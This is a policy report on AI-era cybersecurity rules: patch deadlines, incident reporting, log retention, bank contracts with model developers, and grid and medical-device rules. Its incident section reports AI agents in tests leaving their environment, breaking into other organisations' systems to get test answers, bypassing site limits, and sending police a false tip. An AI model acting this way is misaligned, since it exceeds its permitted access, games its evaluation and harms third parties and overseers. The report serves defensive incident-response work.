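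A bank should deal with a high-severity flaw within five days, but the supplier has seven days to write the patch, or 15 if AI is unlikely to exploit the flaw. The bank may therefore have to rely on temporary measures until the patch arrives. CERT-In asks suppliers to help by recommending firewall rules or features to switch off. It also expects them to explain how to undo a patch that causes problems.

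### One flaw, hour by hour

Suppose attackers have begun using a critical flaw in the software that handles file uploads on the bank's complaints website. The site is open to the internet and feeds the dispute agent, so the 12-hour target applies. The bank counts the 12 hours from the supplier's alert.

| Time | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The alert arrives with a patch |
| 09:30 | Engineers search the bank's software bills of materials and find the component on the public website and an internal archive server |
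| 10:00 | They switch off uploads and suspend the agent's power to issue refunds, and staff take urgent disputes by phone |
| 10:30 | The security team starts searching the logs for signs of a break-in |
| 12:00 | Engineers install the patch on a test copy and check that the payment system still enforces its refund limits |
| 15:00 | They patch one public server and watch it for errors |
| 17:00 | They patch the others and scan them to confirm that the flaw is gone |
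| 19:00 | The log search finds nothing, and a manager restores uploads and refunds |
| 21:00 | The 12-hour target expires |
| 09:00 next day | The one-day target for the archive server expires |

The most important step is at 10:00, when the bank closes the route that attackers are using. The bank can then take the remaining steps carefully. Without a bill of materials, the 09:30 step could easily take three days.

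If the security team found a break-in at 11:00, the bank would also have to report it to CERT-In by 17:00, while it was patching its servers. That six-hour deadline is binding, so the bank needs different people for the report and the repair. If the flaw were in the developer's servers, the bank could only disconnect the agent and wait for the developer to fix it.

### Whether the model's developer counts as a supplier

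The June guidelines cover API suppliers that operate in India, and a company that sells access to a model fits this description. A company with no office in India could argue that it doesn't operate there, but its case would be weak if it had paying Indian customers.

The developer would then have the same responsibilities as any other supplier, as a matter of good practice, not law. For example, if a flaw in its API exposed one customer's conversations to another, it should tell the bank and CERT-In immediately, suggest a temporary safeguard and follow the patch timetable. It should also keep a security assessment, a plan for fixing known flaws, test reports and proof of secure development. CERT-In also wants suppliers to use AI to look for weaknesses in their products, which should be easy for an AI developer.

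The guidelines devote much less text to the danger that prompted them. A developer could meet every patching target and still sell criminals a model that is very good at hacking. One sentence calls for organisations to add safeguards against the misuse of AI systems, including for automated exploitation and writing malicious code. The developer should read this as covering its own model, but the sentence sets no test, threshold or deadline.

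The duty to disclose flaws could cover those a developer's model finds in other companies' software. CERT-In wants to hear immediately about any critical or high-severity flaw "affecting deployed systems, products, software", without limiting this to the supplier's own products. If the model found 1,000 such flaws in other companies' software, a literal reading would have the developer send CERT-In and every affected organisation all 1,000 before anyone had written a patch. Security researchers normally tell the maker first and give it time to prepare a fix, because a long list of unpatched flaws is extremely valuable to thieves. CERT-In probably meant only the supplier's own products, and it should add a sentence saying so.

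The American order has a better arrangement for this situation, a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches should come first.

### American deadlines

On the same day that CERT-In issued its supplier guidelines, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a binding directive on fixing security flaws. It applies only to civilian federal agencies, which must start meeting its deadlines on 7 December 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* explains how four yes-or-no questions determine the deadline: whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether the system is open to the public, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives total control. If three or more answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw.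 Agencies never have more than 14 days to fix a flaw that attackers are known to have used.

| Example | CERT-In's target | CISA's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited, public, automatable, total control | 12 hours where feasible | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Critical and public, not yet exploited, automatable, total control | 1 day | 3 days |
| Known exploited, internal, not automatable, partial control | 1 day, or other documented safeguards | 14 days |
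| High severity, internal, not yet exploited, not automatable | 5 days | The next major upgrade |

The bank's upload flaw belongs in the first row. Agencies have three days to deal with it, six times as long as CERT-In gives, and they too can disable the system or take it off the internet instead of patching (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). CISA chose this deadline over 24 hours because it considered three days both fast and achievable.

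The more important difference, shown in the last row, is that CISA lets agencies postpone minor work to make time for urgent repairs. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that when CISA analysed one agency's flaws, only 1% needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. CERT-In gives every high-severity flaw five days, subject to a vague allowance for risk. A security team with 500 such flaws would do better to use CISA's four questions to choose which ones get CERT-In's 12-hour deadline.

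Cloud companies that serve the US government face similar deadlines. FedRAMP (2026) is also making its new repair rules mandatory on 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, it will revoke the certification of services that don't follow them. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. CERT-In's suppliers could use the same assumption to decide which half of their timetable applies.

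### Hospitals, factories and the value of speed

Even three days may be too short for many organisations. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited flaws, doubted that more than 100 agencies could meet that deadline today. CyberScoop reported that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, and that the median repair took 43 days. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* expected smaller organisations to struggle most, because "you can't just say 'remediate faster'".

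A hospital can't restart a ventilator to install a patch while someone is using it, and may have to wait for the manufacturer to confirm that the patch won't affect treatment. A factory may have to stop a production line and retest its safety systems. Hasty updates can also cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations.

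CERT-In gives suppliers up to 15 days to patch a critical flaw in factory equipment, even when AI could exploit it. But the Blueprint sets no separate times for the factory that owns the equipment, so the factory could have a 12-hour target for a patch that won't exist for two weeks. The realistic way to meet that target is to isolate the equipment. A hospital that already keeps its scanners on a separate network can disconnect it within minutes and continue to scan patients. One that has everything on a single network must choose between risking an attack and closing a department. The Blueprint recommends separating such networks, which is more useful to hospitals and factories than its timetable.

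The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This suggests that most organisations would gain more from cutting the time they take to fix a known flaw from two months to two weeks than from cutting it from two days to 12 hours. Repair times still matter, since prompt patching is part of good practice, but some organisations would gain more from work unrelated to patching. The Indian company that stored its passwords in plain text, for instance, could have met every target in the Blueprint and still let the agents in.

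The finding describes the attacks of autumn 2026, in which attackers mostly used models weaker than the best ones. When attackers have an open model as good as Mythos at finding unknown flaws, more attacks will begin before a patch exists, and good patching alone won't stop them. An organisation's safety will then depend on how quickly it can disconnect a system and how little an intruder can reach from it. Both take months to prepare, so a hospital with one security engineer should probably start on them once it has fixed its passwords and its oldest known flaws.

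## Detecting, reporting and learning from incidents

An organisation can disconnect a system only once somebody knows something is wrong. In 2026, AI agents that American developers were testing entered the systems of outside organisations. Most of the known victims learned about it weeks or months later, from the developer.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In disclosed several cases in which AI agents had read business records, including personal data, on live systems. It did so in a "critical" advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". None of the affected organisations had detected the access, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says "most" had not, but the other press accounts agree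 with NDTV.

The weaknesses CERT-In listed were conventional: keys left in source code, forgotten test interfaces that were still online, and administrators' pages protected only by a password. A login with a valid key looks normal, which probably explains why nobody noticed. The bank therefore has to monitor for valid accounts that behave strangely, such as a refund account that usually opens ten records an hour and suddenly opens 10,000. It could also leave a fake key in its code and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

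Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* reports that CERT-In didn't name the organisations or the developers, or disclose how many organisations and records were involved. A senior official told The Indian Express that the incidents mostly affected IT services and financial companies. CERT-In's preliminary view was that the developers' timely warning limited the damage.

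The advisory also covers criminals who use freely available agent software to attack Indian companies. These tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only part of the problem suffered a second, larger attack within days. According to Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents*, CERT-In advises organisations to treat a system as compromised until investigators have "forensically cleared" it.

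### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In the best-documented case, unusually, the victim noticed the intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards off. The models left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort alerts. It informed law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later.

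Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to an open model on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If the bank keeps an open model as a fallback for its dispute agent, it should also test whether that model can read attack logs. Using that model in an investigation would keep customers' data inside the bank.

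OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Staff who read a random 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

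On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious incidents, many of them on government websites. Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions instead of stopping. One model sent Philadelphia's police a false homicide tip, which the department marked as spam. The police told the public the same day and called the delay in reporting it "unacceptable" (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Another model submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department processed (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

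| What the models did | When | When the developer found out | When the affected organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | July 2026 | July | Within days, through its own monitoring |
| Entered three other organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| Sent the false tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |
| Submitted visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |

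Most of the delay in notifying victims came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. It began notifying victims in July, three days after it had identified the incidents. Other developers have also been slow. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. The article's author counts more than 80 incidents at four developers, while the companies have disclosed roughly 30. However, the count of 80 is his own, and he sells security services.

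### When the AI system is the source

An incident is usually defined as someone endangering the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which doesn't fit these events well because it assumes the system is the target. Hugging Face clearly had an incident. But when Claude entered the three organisations' systems, Anthropic's weights stayed secret and its servers kept running. A developer that triggers its response plan only when its own systems are in danger might do nothing, even though it is the only company with a full record of what the agent did.

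CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used an even narrower definition in an earlier exercise, held in 2024 with more than 50 AI experts. According to SecurityWeek, it counted only events serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention. Read literally, that would leave out the silent theft of a model's weights, because the original model would still work as before.

NIST, the NSA and CISA partly filled the gap by defining "control incident" in the ten practices for training and testing agents that they published on 16 October. The limits that an agent breaks can be implicit, so the operator doesn't need to have written "do not apply for visas". The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the bank's agent tried to split a 15,000-rupee refund and the payment system rejected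 the second half, the bank should record the attempt as a near-miss even though it lost nothing.

According to the National Law Review, the definition excludes agents that obey a prompt injection or act on a deliberately planted backdoor. The exclusion makes sense for anyone studying why models misbehave. The bank should restrict what the agent can read and do if an attacker gave the order, but if nobody did, the developer may also have to change how it trains the model.

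The distinction is much less useful in the first hour, when the bank sees a strange payment but doesn't know what caused it. The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot, which is right for emergency response. The bank should suspend the agent before classifying the incident.

### The ten practices

The practices are voluntary and cover five stages. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers. The last column adapts them for the bank.

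| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit the agent's access, hold drills, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk | Practise suspending the agent, and get a developer contact who answers at night |
| Detect | Define what the agent may do, monitor it at several levels, and attack-test the monitors | Set an alert for anything the agent's account does beyond looking up and refunding disputes |
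| Respond | Preserve evidence, shut the agent down, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials it reached | Save the logs, then check other agents that use the same model |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the original complaint on a test system before restoring refunds |
| Report | Tell affected parties and the authorities, and the public where appropriate | Tell CERT-In, affected customers and the owner of any system that the agent entered |

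The evidence to preserve includes model weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter without detection. The agencies also want developers to keep records of the actions that a safeguard rejected, because failed attempts can show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and so should AI models from a different family than the one under investigation, since a related model may share its faults.

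A developer should notify every organisation whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. The Indian organisations would have needed these records because their own logs would mostly show valid logins.

If an incident happens during training, a developer that responds by simply training the model not to trigger the alarm may teach it to hide the same behaviour better. The agencies advise designing the recovery so that it neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

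Nobody has yet published evidence of how well the ten practices work, but Anthropic's July report gives some reason for optimism. The company concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The practices call for network restrictions and real-time monitoring.

The agencies name the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network as levels to monitor. As a TechRadar article points out, they omit the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The bank, as a deployer, should therefore also monitor the payment system's own record of what the agent's account did.

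### Reporting deadlines

The main pending American rule is for critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its September target for the rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and could cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

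On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must fix security incidents involving their models and tell affected parties about them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that its statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, the ten practices described sharing details of control incidents with CAISSI and the NSA as voluntary. The announcement alone probably did not create a legal duty, but a developer would be wise to notify victims anyway.

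| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Any organisation, to CERT-In | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing about it from someone else | Binding |
| India's data protection rules | Companies that decide how to use personal data, to the Data Protection Board and affected people | Without delay, with details to the board within 72 hours | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | From May 2027 |
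| EU code for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Learning that the model was involved | Voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires reports without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Binding |
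| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | Covered infrastructure companies, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, or paying the ransom | Awaiting the final rule |
| White House announcement, 2026 | AI companies, to affected parties | None in press accounts | A security incident involving their model | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |

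### One event under every rule

Suppose the bank has given its dispute agent a web browser to check merchants' refund policies. At 22:00 on Sunday, the agent reads a complaint with a screenshot that happens to show a merchant's password for a payment processor, which is also an Indian company. Nobody asks the agent to use the password, but it logs in to check the transfer and reads the records of 300 customers.

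The developer's monitoring software flags the session at 10:00 on Tuesday. An analyst reads the alert at 15:00 on Wednesday and calls the bank at 16:00. The bank calls the processor at 17:00. This is a control incident in which the bank's agent is the source and the processor's system is the target.

Under CERT-In's directions, the bank must report by 22:00 on Wednesday and the processor by 23:00, because a phone call starts the clock just as an alert would. Neither company can rely on the other to report. The developer probably has to report too, since the agent entered a computer in India. Its deadline is 21:00 on Wednesday if it "noticed" when the analyst read the alert, but 16:00 on Tuesday if the automatic alert counts. If the later deadline applies, all three companies could report on time and CERT-In would still hear nothing for 71 hours after the break-in.

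California's law mostly defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A single unauthorised login doesn't qualify. New York's definition is similar.

If someone reads 300 records in India, that is unlikely to count as a serious incident under the EU code. CIRCIA probably wouldn't cover it either, even if the final rule were in force, because the developer's own systems suffered no substantial harm.

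Under the White House announcement, the developer should make sure that the bank and the processor both know about the incident. If the same incident happened after May 2027, the companies responsible for the 300 customers' data would also have to inform those customers and India's Data Protection Board.

CERT-In's deadline is therefore the only clearly enforceable one. The same deadline would apply if an attacker had hidden an instruction in the complaint, so the bank can report before it knows why the agent logged in. Banks may also have to report separately to their own regulator.

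It is less clear whether the bank would have to report an agent that split a refund without entering anyone else's system. The Quint argues that an ordinary AI error isn't automatically reportable but a compromised model may be, and calls for CERT-In to publish examples. Until it does, filing a short report as a precaution is safer than not reporting.

### Testing the six-hour rule

The rule's biggest weakness is that the reporting deadline doesn't start until a company learns of an incident, which can take months if its monitoring is poor. The Indian organisations in the October advisory had no deadline until a developer or CERT-In told them about the intrusion. A company that invests in detection will notice more incidents, file more reports and face more questions than a competitor that doesn't.

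CERT-In also described the developers' disclosures as voluntary, although its FAQs apply the reporting rule to any entity. The agency may doubt that the rule binds foreign developers, or it may have avoided the question to encourage more disclosures. Either way, the October cases don't show that the deadline made anybody report.

The evidence on early compliance is thin. The Quint's figure of 15 entities reporting on time by early 2023 comes from right-to-information replies, and the article doesn't say who requested them. Thousands of companies probably had reportable incidents, which would make the figure alarming, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many did. The government exempted the agency from the right-to-information law in November 2023, so a researcher can't easily repeat the request.

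CERT-In's head, Sanjay Bahl, has defended the six-hour reporting rule, saying it "really helped" during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025, because the agency could look into suspicious activity immediately and warn others (PTI, *AI making phishing attempts more targeted*, 2025). The benefit is plausible, but the claim comes from the agency that runs the scheme, and organisations were already on high alert at the time.

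In slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, warns against deadlines that don't leave time for thorough analysis. It also warns governments not to assume that companies can respond to incidents just because they must report them.

The second warning is more persuasive, because CERT-In's FAQs allow a company to report what it knows within six hours and add details later. The bank can write "our agent logged into another company's system, cause unknown" in a few minutes. But if an AI-assisted attack takes only a few hours, a report filed just before the deadline may come too late to help the first victim, even if it helps CERT-In warn other organisations.

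CERT-In could make the rule more effective by also asking when each incident began. It could then publish the typical time between a break-in and its discovery, and compare sectors. With permission, auditors could also use a fake key and time how long the organisation takes to notice.

### How long to keep logs

CERT-In's binding minimum of 180 days for keeping logs would have covered many of the delays in 2026, including Australia's 84 days. It would have been too short for the January case that Anthropic disclosed in September. An organisation that first heard of such an intrusion then, and had kept only 180 days of logs, would have little left to investigate.

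Other rules and proposals set longer periods for keeping records. From May 2027, India's data protection rules will require companies to keep relevant logs for a year. CISA proposed two years for records of incidents under CIRCIA, and developers that sign the EU code agree to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. The American and European periods apply only after someone has found an incident, so they don't help if the company has already deleted its ordinary logs.

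Storage is cheap enough for the bank to do better. If the agent handles 10,000 disputes a day and each produces 100 kilobytes of text, the logs take up one gigabyte a day. Two years of logs would fit on one ordinary drive.

Protecting privacy is harder because complaints contain names, account numbers and sometimes passwords. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's May workshop saw a conflict between keeping logs of prompts, outputs and tool use and protecting the sensitive information in them. The bank could mask account numbers, encrypt the rest of each log and require two people to open it. It should also synchronise the clocks on every part of the system, as CERT-In's AI guidelines recommend, so that investigators can match a tool request to the payment it caused.

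The bank can't preserve records that only the developer holds. If the developer deletes the model's full outputs after 30 days, the bank may never be able to tell from its own two years of logs why the agent acted as it did. The contract should require the developer to keep those outputs for as long as the bank keeps its logs, or at least to preserve them when the bank asks. ExecutiveGov reported that the NIST workshop also identified a need for contracts that specify who must notify whom.

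The bank should also plan for a break-in caused by somebody else's agent. In a checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's incident plan covers a supplier's internal test that breaches the company's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what customers are owed. The bank should request the agent's transcript and a list of every credential the agent saw.

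### Revising NIST's incident guide

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to handling incidents. NIST published it in April 2025 as a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework for incident response teams everywhere, and the ten practices build on it.

In Internal Report 8621, its summary of the May workshop, NIST described how it plans to adapt the guide for AI. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harmful actions. NIST also plans to examine what organisations should log about a model, which could lead to changes in SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. A new community of interest would hold practice exercises and exchange lessons. MeriTalk noted that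 the plan sets no deadlines.

Dividing the guide this way would let specialists in model behaviour write Part B, but the bank's staff on duty could have trouble knowing which part to open. They would need Part A if a complaint contained a hidden instruction, and Part B if the agent split a refund by itself. NIST could avoid this problem by starting both parts with the same few steps for stopping the agent, saving the evidence and warning anyone it may have harmed.

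NIST also needs a steady supply of cases. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look, but it looked only because OpenAI had published an account of its own. Reports of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA are voluntary, and they won't prompt other developers to search their records unless the agencies pass on the lessons. The agencies could do this without naming the companies, as CERT-In did in October, while giving enough technical detail to show other developers what to look for.

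## Meeting the rules for banks, power grids and hospitals

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has no general power over an American model developer, but it can forbid Indian banks from buying important technology from a supplier that refuses certain terms. The developer then has to accept those terms or lose the banks as customers. Most sector rules affect developers in this way, without naming them. Narayanan and colleagues point out that Indian cybersecurity law has no specific provisions on suppliers of information technology services. A bank therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the developer.

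### What the Reserve Bank requires

The main binding rules are the outsourcing directions the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued on 28 November 2025 under the Banking Regulation Act. New technology contracts had to comply immediately, and existing ones by 10 April 2026 at the latest.

The directions cover cloud computing, and the bank sends its customers' payment records to the developer's machines. A service also counts as "material" if the theft of customer information could seriously affect customers. But the directions exclude software that a bank licenses or subscribes to, and off-the-shelf products with little or no customisation, so the developer might argue that they don't apply to it. The bank should assume that they do, because the Reserve Bank has the final word on what they mean.

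The hardest requirement to meet is incident reporting. The bank must report a cyber incident to the Reserve Bank within six hours of the supplier detecting it, whereas CERT-In's six hours start when the bank learns of it. When the dispute agent logged into the payment processor, the developer called the bank 30 hours after the automatic alert and one hour after an analyst read it. If the automatic alert counts as detection, the Reserve Bank's deadline had passed 24 hours before the call. If only the analyst's reading counts, the bank had five hours left to report.

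The directions allow several banks to share one audit of a common supplier, and allow a bank to rely on a globally recognised certificate if its risk assessment supports doing so. However, a contract with a foreign supplier must still give the bank and the Reserve Bank the right to inspect the supplier.

Contracts must also keep data in India where other rules require it, and the Reserve Bank has required this for payment data since 2018. If the developer stores the agent's requests on American servers for 30 days, the bank may be breaking that rule. Investigators would like the records kept longer, which would make the problem worse. The bank can reduce the risk by replacing names and account numbers with codes before it sends a complaint. It can also ask for storage in India, which OpenAI began offering to business customers in 2025.

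### Checking a model that the bank can't open

In its June draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India expected banks to validate every outside model themselves, even if the supplier provided certificates. Banks were expected to secure enough technical documentation for this through their contracts with suppliers. A developer that keeps its model's design and training data secret would be unlikely to agree to such terms.

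The Reserve Bank relaxed this in the final version on 3 December 2026. A bank without access to a model's design or training data can now test the model's outputs against set benchmarks, try the model on past cases and check whether its answers are stable (Kumari, 2026, *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*). For the dispute agent, the bank could replay 5,000 closed disputes whose correct outcomes it knows, running each one ten times. The bank would learn more about wrong refunds from this than from a description of the model's architecture.

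The final text is guidance with no start date. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that banks can also adjust their contract terms when information about a model isn't available, although they remain accountable for what the model does. This is realistic, but it weakens banks' position in negotiations. Under the draft, a bank could have told a developer that its regulator expected the documents, but the developer can now reply that the regulator lets banks manage without them.

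The Reserve Bank was less flexible about agents. Kumari reports that it set extra safeguards for models that can use tools or act by themselves, including human oversight and checks on their outputs. Banks also need a way to override or shut down a model, but the Reserve Bank set no uniform standard for such "kill switches". Further requirements may follow, because the Reserve Bank plans to review the cyber risks that supervised firms create by using AI tools, according to Mint's *RBI, Sebi bolster cyber shield for financial sector players*.

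### Securities firms and American banks

An Indian bank that also sells investments may have a second regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which has its own cyber resilience framework. SEBI's *Technical Clarifications to Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF)*, a circular from August 2025, limits the overlap. The framework applies only to systems that a firm uses exclusively for SEBI-regulated business, and SEBI accepts equivalent measures under another regulator's rules, as TaxGuru explains. The framework doesn't cover the dispute agent, which handles ordinary payments, but it would cover a similar agent that handled only complaints about share trades.

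SEBI has yet to issue its specific rules on AI. In May 2026 it set up a task force on AI-related cyber risks, whose work includes reviewing the security of outside suppliers (Tiwari, *Sebi flags AI-led cyber risks, sets up task force for market safeguards*, 2026). In November its chairman promised AI guidelines "soon", with human oversight of critical decisions (Mint, *Sebi to issue AI guidelines for capital markets soon*, 2026).

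American bank regulators also reach suppliers through the banks that buy from them. Their joint guidance of June 2023 advises banks to investigate suppliers before signing a contract, monitor them afterwards and plan how to end the relationship. In February 2026 the Treasury released a voluntary AI risk framework for financial firms, with 230 control objectives.

The United States also has a more direct route. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Since 2022, suppliers of those services have had to warn their bank customers as soon as possible about incidents likely to cause serious disruption for four hours or more. An American bank might therefore be legally entitled to a warning that the Indian bank has to negotiate for. The rule wouldn't help with the agent's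 login to the payment processor, though, because it didn't disrupt any service.

### What to put in the contract

The table turns the Reserve Bank's requirements into terms for the dispute agent. The periods of notice and the developer's responses are estimates.

| Subject | What the bank should ask for | Likely response from a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of security | A yearly report from an outside assessor that names the systems and controls tested | Accept |
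| Inspection | A right for the bank and the Reserve Bank to inspect, normally through a shared audit | Resist visits to data centres |
| Model changes | A fixed version, 30 days' notice of any change that could affect answers, and 180 days' notice of withdrawal | Accept a fixed version, but offer less notice |
| Incident alerts | A call within two hours of any alert about the bank's account, including automatic ones | Refuse to count automatic alerts |
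| Records | The model's full outputs for two years, stored in India | Refuse, or charge extra |
| Regulator's orders | Compliance with Reserve Bank directions that concern the service | Refuse an open-ended promise |
| Exit | Six months of continued service after the contract ends, then proof of deletion | Accept, unless a government orders it to stop |
| Losses | Payment for wrong refunds that result from the developer's breach of contract | Accept only up to a limit |

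Developers' published terms support several of these predictions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer business customers assessors' reports under SOC 2, a widely used American auditing scheme. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a third of what the bank wants. OpenAI's standard business terms that year limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The company normally kept API records for no more than 30 days. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually private, so a smaller bank can't find out what to ask for.

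The developer has a good reason to refuse visits, because letting auditors from 500 banks into its data centres would make the model weights harder to protect. A shared audit by a firm the developer has vetted avoids this.

The developer's objection to calling about every automatic alert is also reasonable, because most alerts are probably harmless. The directions require contracts to give banks access to the supplier's relevant logs and alerts. As a compromise, the developer could therefore send alerts about the bank's account straight to the bank's security team. The bank would then decide which ones to report, without waiting for an analyst in another time zone.

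The promise to obey the Reserve Bank will be harder to settle. An American developer won't want to promise to follow orders that a foreign central bank hasn't written yet. The bank signing the contract could accept a promise to follow existing directions, plus a right to leave without penalty if the developer rejects a new one. But the Reserve Bank's text has no exception for this compromise, so the bank should get the Reserve Bank's approval first.

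Some banks may be better off buying the same model through a large cloud company. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have offered special terms to financial firms for years, including inspection rights for regulators. A bank would have to check that these terms cover the model as well as the machines it runs on.

For an exit clause to be useful, the bank should keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, test cases and any examples it used for fine-tuning, because it can't move a fine-tuned version of a closed model to another supplier. The clause would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models under American export controls. The directions require banks to monitor government policy in a foreign supplier's country and to have a contingency plan, so the bank's fallback has to work without the developer's help.

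### Power grids

In North America, the companies that own and operate the power grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). American companies can face fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. One of the standards, CIP-013, covers purchases from suppliers. For example, it requires a grid company to plan how suppliers will tell it about incidents and how it will check that software is genuine.

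Whether a grid company can connect a hosted model to a control system depends partly on how quickly a mistake could cause harm. The strictest requirements cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would apply to a model that opens circuit breakers, but not to one that plans next month's maintenance. To use the first kind, the company would have to control who can enter the rooms where the model runs, vet the people with access and record how each machine is set up. It can't realistically do this in a developer's data centre that serves thousands of other customers. The standards don't ban cloud services, and NERC has been working on rules for them since 2023.

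India's rule is simpler. The Central Electricity Authority's 2021 guidelines require power companies to isolate their control systems completely from any internet-facing system. A model that a company reaches through an online API therefore can't control a substation directly.

The model can still give advice. The power company could send a copy of its sensor readings out to the model through a one-way link, and an engineer could read the model's recommendation and decide whether to act on it. In December 2025 CISA and its foreign partners recommended similar one-way designs and advised against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

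### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds medical device makers responsible for their devices' security, even if another company hosts the model a device uses. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, commit to security updates and list the device's software components. A maker that relies on a hosted model would have the same trouble completing that list as the bank would.

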